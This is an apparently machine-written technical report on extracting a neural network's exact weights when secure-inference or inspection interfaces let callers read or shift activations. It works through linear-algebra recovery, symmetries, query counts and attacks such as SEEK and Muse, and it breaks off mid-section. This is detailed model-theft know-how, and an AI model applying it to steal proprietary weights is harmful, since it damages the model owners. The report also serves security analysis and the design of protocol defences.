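# Recovering a neural network's weights layer by layer when an interface exposes its activations

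## What counts as recovering a network's weights, and what can an interface expose?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed sequence of simple steps. Most of the steps multiply the numbers by a table of constants called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same every time the network runs. Many companies keep their weights secret and let outsiders run the network only through an interface, which takes an input and returns a result computed on the company's machines. Weight recovery means working out the weights from these inputs and results. Security researchers usually treat it as the strictest form of "model extraction", a term that also covers less exact kinds of copying.

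The difficulty of recovering a network's weights depends mostly on what the interface returns. Recovering them from the final output alone is a difficult problem in cryptanalysis. If the interface also returns a layer's inputs and outputs, the caller can find that layer's weights by solving linear equations, and can then do the same for the next layer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

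A *linear layer* takes a vector $x$ and computes $y = Wx + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants called biases. (Mathematicians would call this map affine because of the bias.) In this report, the *width* of the layer is the number of entries in its input $x$, whereas *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) counts the entries of the output.

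Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer, so networks have a non-linear function between them. A common choice is the *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A *pre-activation* is the output of a linear layer before the non-linear function is applied. An *activation* is any vector of intermediate values that the network computes between its input and its output. Pre-activations are therefore activations too, though some authors use the word only for the output of the non-linear function.

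Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$z = W_1x + b_1,\qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z),\qquad f(x) = W_2h + b_2,$$

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}3\\-2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\end{pmatrix},\quad b_2=1.$$

Both linear layers have width 2. Each row of $W_1$, together with its bias and the ReLU that follows, is one neuron. On the input $(1,1)$, the pre-activation is $z=(4,2)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is $2\cdot4-3\cdot2+1=3$. On $(1,0)$, the pre-activation is $(5,-1)$, which the ReLU changes to $(5,0)$, so the output is 11. Recovering the network means finding all nine of its parameters, six in the first layer and three in the second.

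A *query* is one run of the network on one input vector. A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector at every position, so each position counts as a query. One request with a thousand tokens makes a thousand queries.

### Four kinds of access

With *output-only access*, the caller chooses inputs and receives only the final output. Commercial language-model services work this way. OpenAI's chat interface returns text and, on request, the log probabilities of the output tokens, although according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* the available settings differ between models. The amount of detail in the output matters. An interface might return all the *logits*, the network's raw scores for each class or token, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) treats this as a toy case. An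 interface might instead return the log probabilities of a few top tokens, or only a *hard label*, the name of the winning class. Evaluators of AI systems speak of "black-box" access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

*Read access* means that the interface returns activations as well. It arises in secure inference, where a client wants an answer from a server's network without revealing the input, and the server wants to give one without revealing the weights. Cryptographic protocols can run the whole network on encrypted numbers, but the non-linear steps are slow. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which these steps take 75 to 90 percent of the total time. Some protocols therefore give the activations to the client, who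 computes the non-linear steps on unencrypted numbers and passes the results back. For transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, this makes inference tens of times faster, but it also gives the client both the input and the output of the linear layers. In the small network, the client would receive $z=(4,2)$ and use it to compute $h$, the input to the second layer. Li and colleagues assume that the client follows the protocol and only keeps a record, so this case counts as reading only.

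*Write access* lets the caller replace or shift activations while the network runs, even if the caller cannot see any of them. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) reports an example in another family of secure-inference protocols. There the server hides each intermediate value behind a random mask, and the client receives the value minus the mask. Suppose the first neuron's pre-activation is 4 and the mask is 7. The client receives −3, which on its own reveals nothing about the 4. But a dishonest client can feed 2 into the next step instead of −3. The network then computes with a pre-activation of 2 + 7 = 9. The client has added 5 to a number it cannot see, and the server cannot detect the change. The client receives only a hard label at the end.

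Some systems give the client write access to activations by design. In the system of *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), the client submits the output of a transformer layer instead of text. A dishonest client could submit a vector that no text would produce and perhaps learn about the weights from the result, so the paper proposes that the client prove cryptographically that the vector came from real tokens.

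*Read with write access* combines the two. For example, users of the research tool NNsight can inspect and overwrite the activations of openly published models running on a remote server. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examines encrypted systems whose weights are secret. In these, the client decrypts a layer's output, applies the ReLU and encrypts the result for the next layer. The design looks much like the one Li and colleagues study, but Kim and Lee allow for a client that sends back any vector it chooses, which the server does not check. So a protocol that gives an honest client only read access can give a dishonest one write access too. An owner assessing how exposed the weights are should probably assume the client is dishonest.

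Speed is one reason to expose activations, and inspection is another. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators who can look inside a model find dangerous capabilities that tests of its outputs miss. They also warn that such access makes it easier to reverse engineer the model and steal its weights. The owner could lose expensive intellectual property, and Jagielski and colleagues add that an attacker can use a copy to prepare further attacks, such as inputs that fool the original.

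### Exact, equivalent and merely similar copies

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish several goals for an attacker. *Exact recovery* produces the original weights, each in its original place. *Functionally equivalent recovery* produces weights that give the same output as the original on every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. The weaker goals are to match the original's answers, mistakes included, on some chosen range of inputs, or to do the same task about as well.

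The weaker goals don't require anybody to find the weights. An imitator can collect inputs, ask the original network to label them, and train a new network on the labels. Jagielski and colleagues did this with public images against a classifier whose owner had trained it on a billion proprietary ones. Such a copy can be useful, but its agreement with the original may stop where the imitator's data stop. The small network shows how. Wherever both hidden neurons have positive pre-activations, the ReLU does nothing and the whole network collapses to

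$$f(x) = x_1 - 11x_2 + 13.$$

An imitator who queried only such inputs could fit this formula perfectly and think they had recovered the network. The formula correctly gives 3 on $(1,1)$, but on $(1,0)$, where the second neuron is off, it gives 14 while the network gives 11. The rest of the subject concerns exact and functionally equivalent recovery, which require the correct output on both inputs.

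"Exact" recovery allows for small errors, because computers round. Chen and Fan use the word for weights with an average error below 0.03 percent. Functional equivalence can be very hard to check, even for someone who holds both sets of weights. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

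### Different weights, same function

Exact recovery differs from functionally equivalent recovery because networks have *symmetries*, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. ReLU networks have two well-known symmetries.

Swapping the two hidden neurons of the small network means exchanging their rows in $W_1$, their biases, and their entries in $W_2$, so that each neuron's value is still multiplied by its own outgoing weight. The swap doesn't change the output, because the output is a sum over the neurons and the order of the terms doesn't matter.

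The other symmetry is positive rescaling, which works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $c$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. A negative factor would not work. With −10 in place of 10, the first neuron's pre-activation on $(1,1)$ would be −40, the ReLU would turn that into zero, and no outgoing weight could restore the neuron's original contribution.

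| Version of the network | First layer (weights; bias) | Second layer (weights; bias) | Pre-activation on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1; 3) and (1, 3; −2) | (2, −3; 1) | (4, 2) | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | (1, 3; −2) and (2, −1; 3) | (−3, 2; 1) | (2, 4) | 3 |
| First neuron rescaled by 10 | (20, −10; 30) and (1, 3; −2) | (0.2, −3; 1) | (40, 2) | 3 |

For a hidden layer of any size, let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons and $D$ a diagonal matrix of positive factors, one per neuron. Reordering replaces $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ with $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^{-1}$, and rescaling replaces them with $DW_1$, $Db_1$ and $W_2D^{-1}$. The same replacements apply to any two consecutive layers of a deeper network. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) notes that the output layer can't be rescaled this way, because no later layer exists to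 undo the factor.

A hidden layer with $d$ neurons thus has $d!$ possible orders and $d$ freely chosen scale factors. At $d=100$, there are more than $10^{157}$ orders. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that any sufficiently regular (technically, "quasianalytic") rule that changes weights and preserves the function across the whole space of possible weights is a combination of reordering and positive rescaling. By their count, each hidden neuron reduces the network's effective number of parameters by one, so the small example has nine parameters but an effective number of seven.

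The theorem covers only rules that work for all weights, and a particular network can have extra symmetries. For instance, a neuron deep in a network may have a negative pre-activation on every input. It then outputs zero, so small changes to its incoming weights do not affect the network's output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce these extra symmetries and proves that, when the layers are wide enough, a sizeable set of weight settings has none.

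All three networks in the table give the same output on every possible input, so a caller who sees only outputs cannot tell which one is running and can at best recover a functionally equivalent network. This loses little in practice, because a reordered or rescaled copy computes the same function as the original. The copy's layers must be consistent with each other, though. Joining the rescaled first layer to the original second layer would give 75 on $(1,1)$, where the network gives 3.

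Reordering works for any non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. Rescaling works mainly for the ReLU and its close relatives, and Deng and colleagues note that it fails for sigmoid and tanh. Transformer attention layers have different kinds of symmetries.

Access to the activations removes most of this ambiguity. Chen and Fan point out that symmetries rule out exact recovery from an ordinary prediction service, but that it becomes possible for a client who can shift intermediate values, because the shifts act on the original network's neurons at their original scale. The table shows how read access helps. The three networks give the same outputs, but their pre-activations on $(1,1)$ are $(4,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(40,2)$, so a caller who can read them can tell from one query which of the three networks it is using. If the interface shuffled the values before returning them, the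 order would be uncertain again, though as Li and colleagues note, a copy with its neurons in the wrong order still runs correctly.

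## Why does reading a layer's input and output reveal its weights?

A linear layer computes $y = Wx + b$ with the same $W$ and $b$ on every query. If a caller can read both $x$ and $y$, the only unknowns are $W$ and $b$, and the equation is linear in them. With enough pairs $(x, y)$, the caller can solve for them with ordinary algebra.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. On the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the caller reads the outputs $(3,-2)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$. Write $(w_1, w_2)$ for the first row of $W$ and $b_1$ for the first bias. The first entries of the three outputs give

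$$w_1 + b_1 = 3,\qquad w_2 + b_1 = 0,\qquad w_1 + w_2 + b_1 = 2.$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves $b_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The second entries give the same left-hand sides, with $-2$, $1$ and $1$ on the right. Their solution is a bias of $-2$ and weights of 0 and 3. Hence

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

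The left-hand sides match because both neurons receive the same input, so the number of outputs doesn't affect how many pairs the caller needs. A layer with width $n$ and $p$ outputs has $(n+1)p$ unknowns, and each pair supplies $p$ equations, so $n+1$ pairs are enough. A layer of width 1,000 with 4,000 outputs has just over four million parameters, and 1,001 pairs determine all of them.

The inputs must be *affinely independent*, which for $n=2$ means that the three points do not lie on one line. In general, the $n+1$ vectors $(x, 1)$, each made by appending a 1 to an input, must be linearly independent. Fewer than $n+1$ inputs never suffice, because any $n$ points all satisfy some equation $v\cdot x = c$ with $v$ not zero. Adding $v$ to a row of $W$ and subtracting $c$ from that row's bias changes none of the observed outputs, so the caller cannot tell the altered layer from the real one.

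Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested the rule on logistic regression, which is a single neuron followed by the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The caller can invert the sigmoid, so the model's input and output give the layer's input and output. With exactly $n+1$ queries per model, the researchers recovered copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tried, with probabilities that differed by less than $10^{-9}$. The models needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. A model with 108 inputs takes 109 queries, regardless of the size of its training set.

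### One query serves every layer

If the interface exposes every layer of a deeper network, each query yields an input-output pair for every linear layer, so the caller does not need separate queries for each one. For example, the small network from the previous section has the following values on the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$.

| Input $x$ | Pre-activation $z$ | After the ReLU, $h$ | Output |
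|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | 11 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 3 |

The first two columns give the first layer's parameters by the method above. The last two give the second layer's parameters through the equations $5w_1 + b = 11$, $2w_1 + w_2 + b = 2$ and $4w_1 + 2w_2 + b = 3$. Doubling the second equation and subtracting the third gives $b = 1$, and then $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -3$, which completes the recovery of all nine parameters from three queries.

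The number of queries needed therefore depends on the widest layer. If a network has layers of widths 100, 500 and 200, then 501 queries can recover all of them, whereas recovering each layer separately would take 803. Li and colleagues make the same count for transformers. This count is a minimum, because the caller chooses only the network's input. Deeper layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, which may not be affinely independent even when the network's inputs are.

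### More pairs than unknowns

With more than $n+1$ pairs, the caller has more equations than unknowns, and small errors in the readings usually mean that no single $W$ and $b$ satisfy all of them. The standard remedy is least squares, which picks the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the total squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert Wx_i + b - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

Let $\tilde X$ be the matrix whose $m$ rows are the vectors $(x_i, 1)$, and let $Y$ be the matrix whose rows are the outputs $y_i$. Provided that $n+1$ of the inputs are affinely independent, the solution is

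$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat W^\top\\ \hat b^\top\end{pmatrix} = (\tilde X^\top \tilde X)^{-1}\tilde X^\top Y .$$

With exactly $n+1$ pairs, this gives the same answer as before. Each further pair also tests whether the caller has understood the layer, because the fit will fail on that pair if they haven't. If the errors are independent of one another, extra pairs average them out, so using four times as many pairs, equally well spread, halves the typical error in the weights.

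This averaging undermines one early defence. Xie, Wu and Sun (2019), in *BAYHENN*, considered secure inference in which the client computes the non-linear steps. They warned that a curious client could reconstruct the weights. To prevent this, they proposed that the server randomly draw several slightly different sets of weights, run the network with each, and let the client average the predictions. They based the security of this scheme on "learning with errors", a problem of solving noisy linear equations that underlies much recent cryptography. That problem is hard because its arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock's does, whereas with ordinary numbers least squares finds a good approximate solution. Wong, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Model with Error*, refuted the security claim both in theory and in experiments. Their attack lets a client who follows the protocol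 recover all the parameters of a single-layer version. For deeper networks, it needs more queries or a client who breaks the protocol, and it yields a model as good as the randomised one.

Xie and colleagues also describe an earlier system, GELU-Net, which limits the number of queries per client. Under the $n+1$ rule, a layer of width 1,000 is safe only while all the clients who might pool their records have made at most 1,000 queries in total.

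### Nearly equal inputs

Three inputs can be affinely independent and still be a poor choice. Suppose the caller queries the two-by-two layer above on $(1,0)$, $(1.001,0)$ and $(1,0.001)$, and the interface rounds its outputs to four decimals. It returns $(3.0000,-2.0000)$, $(3.0020,-2.0000)$ and $(2.9990,-1.9970)$. To find the first weight, the caller divides a difference in outputs by a difference in inputs:

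$$\frac{3.0020-3.0000}{0.001} = 2.$$

This is correct only because the layer's weights are whole numbers, so rounding changed nothing. If the weight were 2.04 instead of 2, the two outputs would begin with 3.04 and 3.04204, the interface would return 3.0400 and 3.0420, and the caller would compute a weight of 2.00 and a bias of 1.04. A rounding error of 0.00004 would produce an error in the weight a thousand times larger, 0.04. In the worst case, with both readings off by 0.00005 in opposite directions, the weight would be wrong by 0.1. The well-spread inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ would have given 2.04 exactly.

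The faulty copy's outputs are right to four decimals near the observed inputs, so the fault is hard to spot there. On the input $(10,0)$, its first output is 21.04 instead of the layer's 21.4.

The *condition number* measures this danger. The singular values of a matrix describe how strongly it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions, and the condition number is the largest divided by the smallest:

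$$\kappa(\tilde X) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}} .$$

When the caller solves with exactly $n+1$ pairs, the relative error in a recovered row, including its bias, is at most $\kappa$ times the relative error in the outputs used to find it. $\kappa$ is about 5.8 for the well-spread inputs and about 5,300 for the nearly equal ones. In the example with 2.04, rounding changed the outputs by about 8 parts in a million, so the error in the row could be at most about 4 percent, and it is actually about 2.3 percent.

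A caller can reduce the error by using more varied inputs, collecting more input-output pairs or obtaining more decimal places. If none of these is possible, the caller can discard the smallest singular values. Li and colleagues had to do this on the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia-70m because their method of undoing a shuffle required nearly equal activations. They set a ceiling $C$ on the condition number and discarded every singular value below $\sigma_{\max}/C$. Each discarded value corresponds to a direction in which the inputs hardly varied, so the caller loses the little information the data contained about that direction but avoids a large error there.

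### Directions the activations never reach

Sometimes the inputs do not vary at all in some direction. Suppose that the two-by-two layer sits deep in a network and that both entries of its input are always equal, as in $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The caller learns that the first row's weights add up to 1 and the second row's to 3, and can learn nothing else about them. The usual choice among the many solutions is the one with the smallest sum of squares, which the *pseudo-inverse* of $\tilde X$ provides:

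$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is very different from $W$, but it gives the correct output whenever the input's two entries are equal. On $(1,0)$, it gives $(1.5,-0.5)$, while the real layer gives $(3,-2)$.

Suppose every observed input satisfies $v\cdot x = c$. Then for any vector $u$, the layer with weights $W + uv^\top$ and bias $b - cu$ matches all the observations, because the added terms sum to $u(v\cdot x - c) = 0$. If the equation also holds for every other activation the network can produce at that layer, the choice of $u$ never affects the output, and any solution gives a functionally equivalent copy. If it held only by chance in the caller's sample, the copy will fail on some inputs.

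The design of some networks guarantees such an equation. If a layer of width 1,000 receives a linear function of 100 numbers, its inputs all lie in a 100-dimensional flat, and 101 input-output pairs are enough to build an equivalent copy. Such an equation also holds when a network encodes a category, such as one of three colours, as three entries of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. The entries always add up to 1, so raising all three weights by 5 and lowering the bias by 5 does not change the layer's output on legitimate inputs.

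Gaps that arise by chance are easier to repair when the caller works through the layers in order. In the small network, the inputs $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ are affinely independent, so they reveal the first layer. But the second hidden neuron outputs zero on all three, so they don't reveal its outgoing weight. Once the caller knows the first layer, they can work out that this neuron turns on when $x_1 + 3x_2 > 2$ and query $(1,1)$ next. In a large network, finding an input that reaches a missing direction may be much harder, but a caller with write access could set the activation directly.

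A copy can also closely match the original's outputs without having the same weights. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a face classifier with 412,160 unknown weights, using only a tenth as many equations as unknowns. Gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, found one of the many possible solutions. Its class probabilities differed from the original's by roughly 0.001, both on test images and on random inputs. The copy was accurate enough for them to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in the training data, but this doesn't establish that it computes the same function as the original.

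### When the interface shows only values after the non-linearity

An interface may show a layer's output only after the ReLU, rather than the pre-activations assumed so far. A positive output still equals the pre-activation, but a zero shows only that the pre-activation was zero or negative. This inequality narrows the possible weights without determining them. For each neuron, the caller therefore needs $n+1$ affinely independent inputs on which the neuron is active, meaning that its pre-activation is positive.

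For the two-by-two layer, the three original inputs are no longer enough:

| Input | Pre-activation | Value shown | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (3, 0) | first |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | second |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | both |
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | both |
| (0, 2) | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | second |

After three inputs, each neuron has only two usable equations. The fourth input, $(2,1)$, gives each neuron a third, which is enough to determine the first neuron's weights. But the second neuron's active inputs, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, lie on one line, so its weights remain ambiguous until the caller adds $(0,2)$.

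The same queries serve every neuron, so the number needed depends on the least active one. If a neuron in a layer of width 1,000 is active on one input in a hundred, the caller should expect to need about 100,000 queries. The weights of a neuron that no input can activate can't be recovered, but that neuron always outputs zero, so the copy can output zero too.

Many recent language models use smoother functions than the ReLU, such as GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, or SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by its sigmoid. As $z$ decreases from zero, both functions dip to a minimum, about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU, and then climb back towards zero. Every positive output therefore comes from exactly one pre-activation, but a small negative output comes from two. A SiLU output of −0.2 could come from about −0.545 or about −2.40. The caller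 can ignore such readings and use the positive ones, as with the ReLU, or try both candidates and keep the one that fits the other equations. GELU and SiLU outputs thus reveal more about the pre-activations than ReLU outputs do, provided that the interface returns enough decimals.

Rounding can lose information even when the activation function is invertible. A sigmoid turns a pre-activation of 10 into 0.99995, which rounds to 1.0000 at four decimals. No finite pre-activation gives exactly 1, so the rounded output can't be inverted. With softmax, adding the same constant to all the inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the caller can recover the rows of $W$ only up to a vector added to all of them. A copy whose rows are all shifted by the same vector still gives the correct probabilities.

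### A model split between two machines

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, state the argument for a case of commercial interest. A company wants to run its language model on a cheap machine that it does not trust, such as a customer's laptop, while a secure server keeps the most valuable part of the weights. It splits the matrix of each important layer into a sum,

$$W = W^{\mathcal C} + W^{\mathcal D},$$

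where the server holds $W^{\mathcal C}$ and the untrusted machine holds $W^{\mathcal D}$. The server's part consists of the $k$ largest singular components of $W$, and the rest goes to the untrusted machine.

In the "insecure inference protocol", the server sends the layer's input $a_{i-1}$ to the untrusted machine. Each machine multiplies this vector by its own part of the weight matrix $W$, and the untrusted machine, whose part is $W^{\mathcal D}$, returns its result. The server adds the two results and applies the non-linear function to obtain $a_i$, which it sends to the untrusted machine as the input to the next layer. The untrusted machine now has both $a_{i-1}$ and $a_i$. After enough queries, its owner can solve for $W$ and subtract $W^{\mathcal D}$ to obtain the part that the server was supposed to protect.

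Refael and colleagues give this as a short worst-case argument and do not test it. They assume that the non-linear function either has no effect, as with a ReLU whose inputs are positive, or is invertible. For an ordinary ReLU layer, the equations therefore hold neuron by neuron, as in the table above. Their layers have no bias, so $n$ independent inputs would be enough, rather than $n+1$.

The split may further reduce the number of pairs needed. Refael and colleagues use the orthogonality of a matrix's singular components to show that withholding only one component is unsafe. Orthogonality also helps an attacker when $k$ is larger. If $W$ has full rank, $W^{\mathcal D}$ reveals which $k$ directions the secret part acts on, but not its effect on them. An attacker who can see the pre-activations would then need only $k$ suitable pairs to determine that effect. Refael and colleagues estimate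 running times for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with $k = 50$. In that setting, about 50 pairs could replace 4,096, if rounding doesn't make the directions too inaccurate.

Their remedy is to hide the input. The server adds a random vector $r$ to $a_{i-1}$ before sending it and later subtracts $W^{\mathcal D}r$, which it has computed in advance. The untrusted machine sees only random numbers, so it has no equations to solve. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) restates both protocols and proves that the masked one is secure against an untrusted machine that follows the protocol, provided that $W^{\mathcal D}$ itself reveals little.

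The mask protects a layer only if the untrusted machine cannot get the values it hides some other way. In the full protocol of Refael and colleagues, the untrusted machine runs the unsplit layers, so it computes the input to any split layer that follows one. The server also sends it a split layer's unmasked output whenever the next layer is unsplit. If a single split layer sat between two unsplit ones, the machine would see both its input and its output and could again solve the linear system for its weights. The configurations they test split whole blocks at the start and end of the model, which probably avoids most such cases.

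## What changes when the caller can also write activations?

A caller with both read and write access can choose a layer's input rather than wait for the network to produce a useful one. Setting the input to zero gives $y = b$, so a single query returns all the biases. To find the weights, the caller sets the input to $te_j$, where $t$ is any non-zero number and $e_j$ is the unit vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The layer then returns

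$$y = tW_{:,j} + b,$$

where $W_{:,j}$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. Subtracting $b$ and dividing by $t$ leaves the column. For the two-by-two layer of the previous section, the inputs $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ return $(1,-2)$, $(3,-2)$ and $(0,1)$. The first output is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the columns $(2,0)$ and $(-1,3)$.

A layer of width $n$ still takes $n+1$ queries, as with read access alone, but the recovered weights are more accurate. Once the caller has subtracted the bias, the equations for the weights have the matrix $tI$, whose condition number is 1, the lowest possible. If the interface rounds to four decimals, each reading is off by at most 0.00005, so each weight is off by at most $0.0001/t$. With $t = 100$, that is at most a millionth, whereas nearly equal inputs in the earlier example turned a weight of 2.04 into 2.00. The gain is smaller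 if the interface keeps a fixed number of significant digits, because larger readings then have larger rounding errors. Even so, a $t$ large enough to make the bias negligible gives nearly every weight to the full precision of the readings.

Unit vectors use noisy readings inefficiently, since each weight depends on only two of them. For a layer of width 3, the caller could instead use the inputs $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$. Adding the first two outputs, subtracting the last two and dividing by 4 gives the first column of $W$. Similar sums give the other columns, so all four readings average out the random noise in every weight. Similar patterns exist for many larger widths. At width 1,023, the typical error is about 45 times smaller than with unit vectors scaled to the same entry size $t$.

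Write access also lets the caller test directions that the network's own activations never reach. If a layer's two inputs are always equal in normal use, the caller cannot separate their weights by reading activations, but can do so by writing $(1,0)$. The caller then learns the true weights even where they don't affect the network's behaviour. This can take many more queries than building an equivalent copy, which requires testing only the directions the activations reach.

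Rarely active neurons also stop being a problem. If the interface shows values only after the ReLU, a neuron with a non-zero weight on entry $j$ becomes active on either $te_j$ or $-te_j$ when $t is large enough. A layer of width 1,000 therefore takes about 2,000 queries, even if it contains a neuron that is active on only one in a hundred ordinary inputs. With read access alone, such a neuron could raise the number to 100,000.

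A caller who can write activations can also recover each layer's weights independently. The caller's chosen vector replaces the earlier layers' output, so an error in recovering one layer doesn't affect the next, and several people can work on different layers at once. If the interface lets the caller overwrite every layer's input in the same query, the widest layer determines the total number of queries, as it does with read access. If it allows only one overwrite per query, the total is the sum of the queries needed for each layer.

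### Shifting an activation instead of replacing it

Some interfaces let the caller add a vector $s$ to an activation $x$ but not replace it, and $x$ itself may stay hidden. If the caller can read the layer's output, this is still enough to find the weights. The caller runs the same network input with and without the shift and subtracts:

$$\bigl(W(x+s)+b\bigr) - \bigl(Wx+b\bigr) = Ws.$$

With $s = te_j$, the difference is $t$ times the $j$-th column of $W$, so one unshifted query and $n$ shifted ones recover all of $W$. They don't recover $b$, because the unshifted output $Wx+b$ mixes the bias with the unknown $x$.

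A ReLU in front of the layer removes this obstacle if the caller can also shift the pre-activations that enter the ReLU. Subtracting a large enough number $M$ from all of them makes them negative, so the ReLU returns zeros whatever their original values were. This *silences* the neurons. A second shift, added after the ReLU, then sets the layer's input to any vector the caller chooses, which has the same effect as replacing the input directly.

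In the secure-inference protocols that Chen and Fan study, the client can make both shifts because it handles the masked values before and after each ReLU.

### When the caller sees only the logits

Now suppose the caller can shift activations anywhere but can read only the $c$ logits. The last layer is easy to recover because its output is the logits. The small network from the first section has a single output. Silencing both hidden neurons makes that output 1, which is the output bias. Adding 1 to the first neuron's silenced value makes the output 3, and adding 1 to the second's instead makes it −2, so the outgoing weights are 2 and −3.

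The pre-activations of the layer before never appear in the output, but the caller can work back to them. The ReLU could hide them by turning negative values into zero, so the caller first adds $M$ to a pre-activation $z$ and then subtracts $M$ after the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z+M)-M = z \qquad\text{whenever } z+M>0.$$

The neuron now passes on its pre-activation unchanged, even when that is negative. It is in its *linear range*.

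On the input $(1,0)$, the small network's hidden pre-activations are 5 and −1. The caller silences the second neuron, puts the first in its linear range and sees an output of 11. The output is now $2z_1 + 1$, so $z_1$ is 5. Silencing the first neuron and putting the second in its linear range gives an output of 4, which equals $-3z_2 + 1$, so $z_2$ is −1. Doing this on three inputs takes six queries and determines the first layer, as the previous section showed. The last layer takes three more queries, so the caller recovers the network's nine parameters with nine queries.

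With $c$ logits, each query supplies $c$ equations instead of one. The caller puts a group $S$ of $c$ neurons in their linear range and silences the rest, so the logits are

$$y = A_S z_S + b,$$

where $z_S$ holds the group's pre-activations and $A_S$ is the $c \times c$ matrix of their outgoing weights. If $A_S$ is invertible, one query gives $c$ pre-activations. A layer with width $n$ and $p$ outputs needs $n+1$ chosen inputs and about $p/c$ queries for each. This comes to $(n+1)p/c$ queries for $(n+1)p$ parameters, or $1/c$ of a query per parameter. For a layer of width 1,000 with 4,000 outputs and a network with 10 logits, the total is 400,400 queries, whereas a caller who could read the layer directly would need 1,001.

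The caller can continue backwards through the network in the same way. With every later ReLU in its linear range, the rest of the network acts as one linear layer, whose matrix is the product of the later weight matrices:

$$A = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_{k+1}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of linear layers and $k$ is the layer under attack. The caller has already recovered every matrix in the product, so the equations for $z_S$ are the same as before, where $A_S$ consists of the columns of $A$ that belong to the group $S$.

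This assumes that those columns are linearly independent. They are dependent if some later layer has fewer than $c$ neurons. For example, if a network has ten logits but a later layer has only four neurons, the caller can recover at most four pre-activations per query. An interface that returns probabilities instead of logits also gives the caller one fewer equation, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Exact dependence is otherwise unlikely in trained weights, but the columns can be nearly dependent. A product of many matrices often has a large condition number, so the caller loses precision in deep networks.

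Errors in the recovered matrices would add to this loss, but the caller can avoid them by measuring $A$ directly. The caller sets layer $k$'s outputs to zero, shifts them one at a time, and reads each column of $A$ from the change in the logits, without needing to know the separate matrices that make up $A$. This takes extra queries but again lets the caller recover each layer independently of the others.

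$M$ must also exceed the largest pre-activation, but not by too much, because a computer that keeps a fixed number of digits loses a small number when adding it to a huge one. The method also works for smoother functions than the ReLU, such as SiLU, which is almost zero for very negative inputs and almost linear for large positive ones. With $M = 20$ and a pre-activation near zero, both approximations are accurate to within one ten-millionth.

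Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues used this kind of attack against secure inference in the 2021 paper that introduced the Muse protocol. According to Chen and Fan, the client shifts the hidden values until the whole inference becomes a linear system, then solves it from the inputs and logits. They say the attack exactly recovers networks up to ten layers deep at $1/c$ of a query per parameter, the rate derived above. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) also say in *SIMC 2.0* that it recovers all the parameters, with far fewer queries than the best attacks that use only outputs.

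### When the caller sees only a hard label

SEEK, the attack that Chen and Fan published in 2022, works even with hard labels. A label gives no equations for the hidden values, because many different sets of logits produce the same label, but the client can still use it to test whether a shift has changed the logits.

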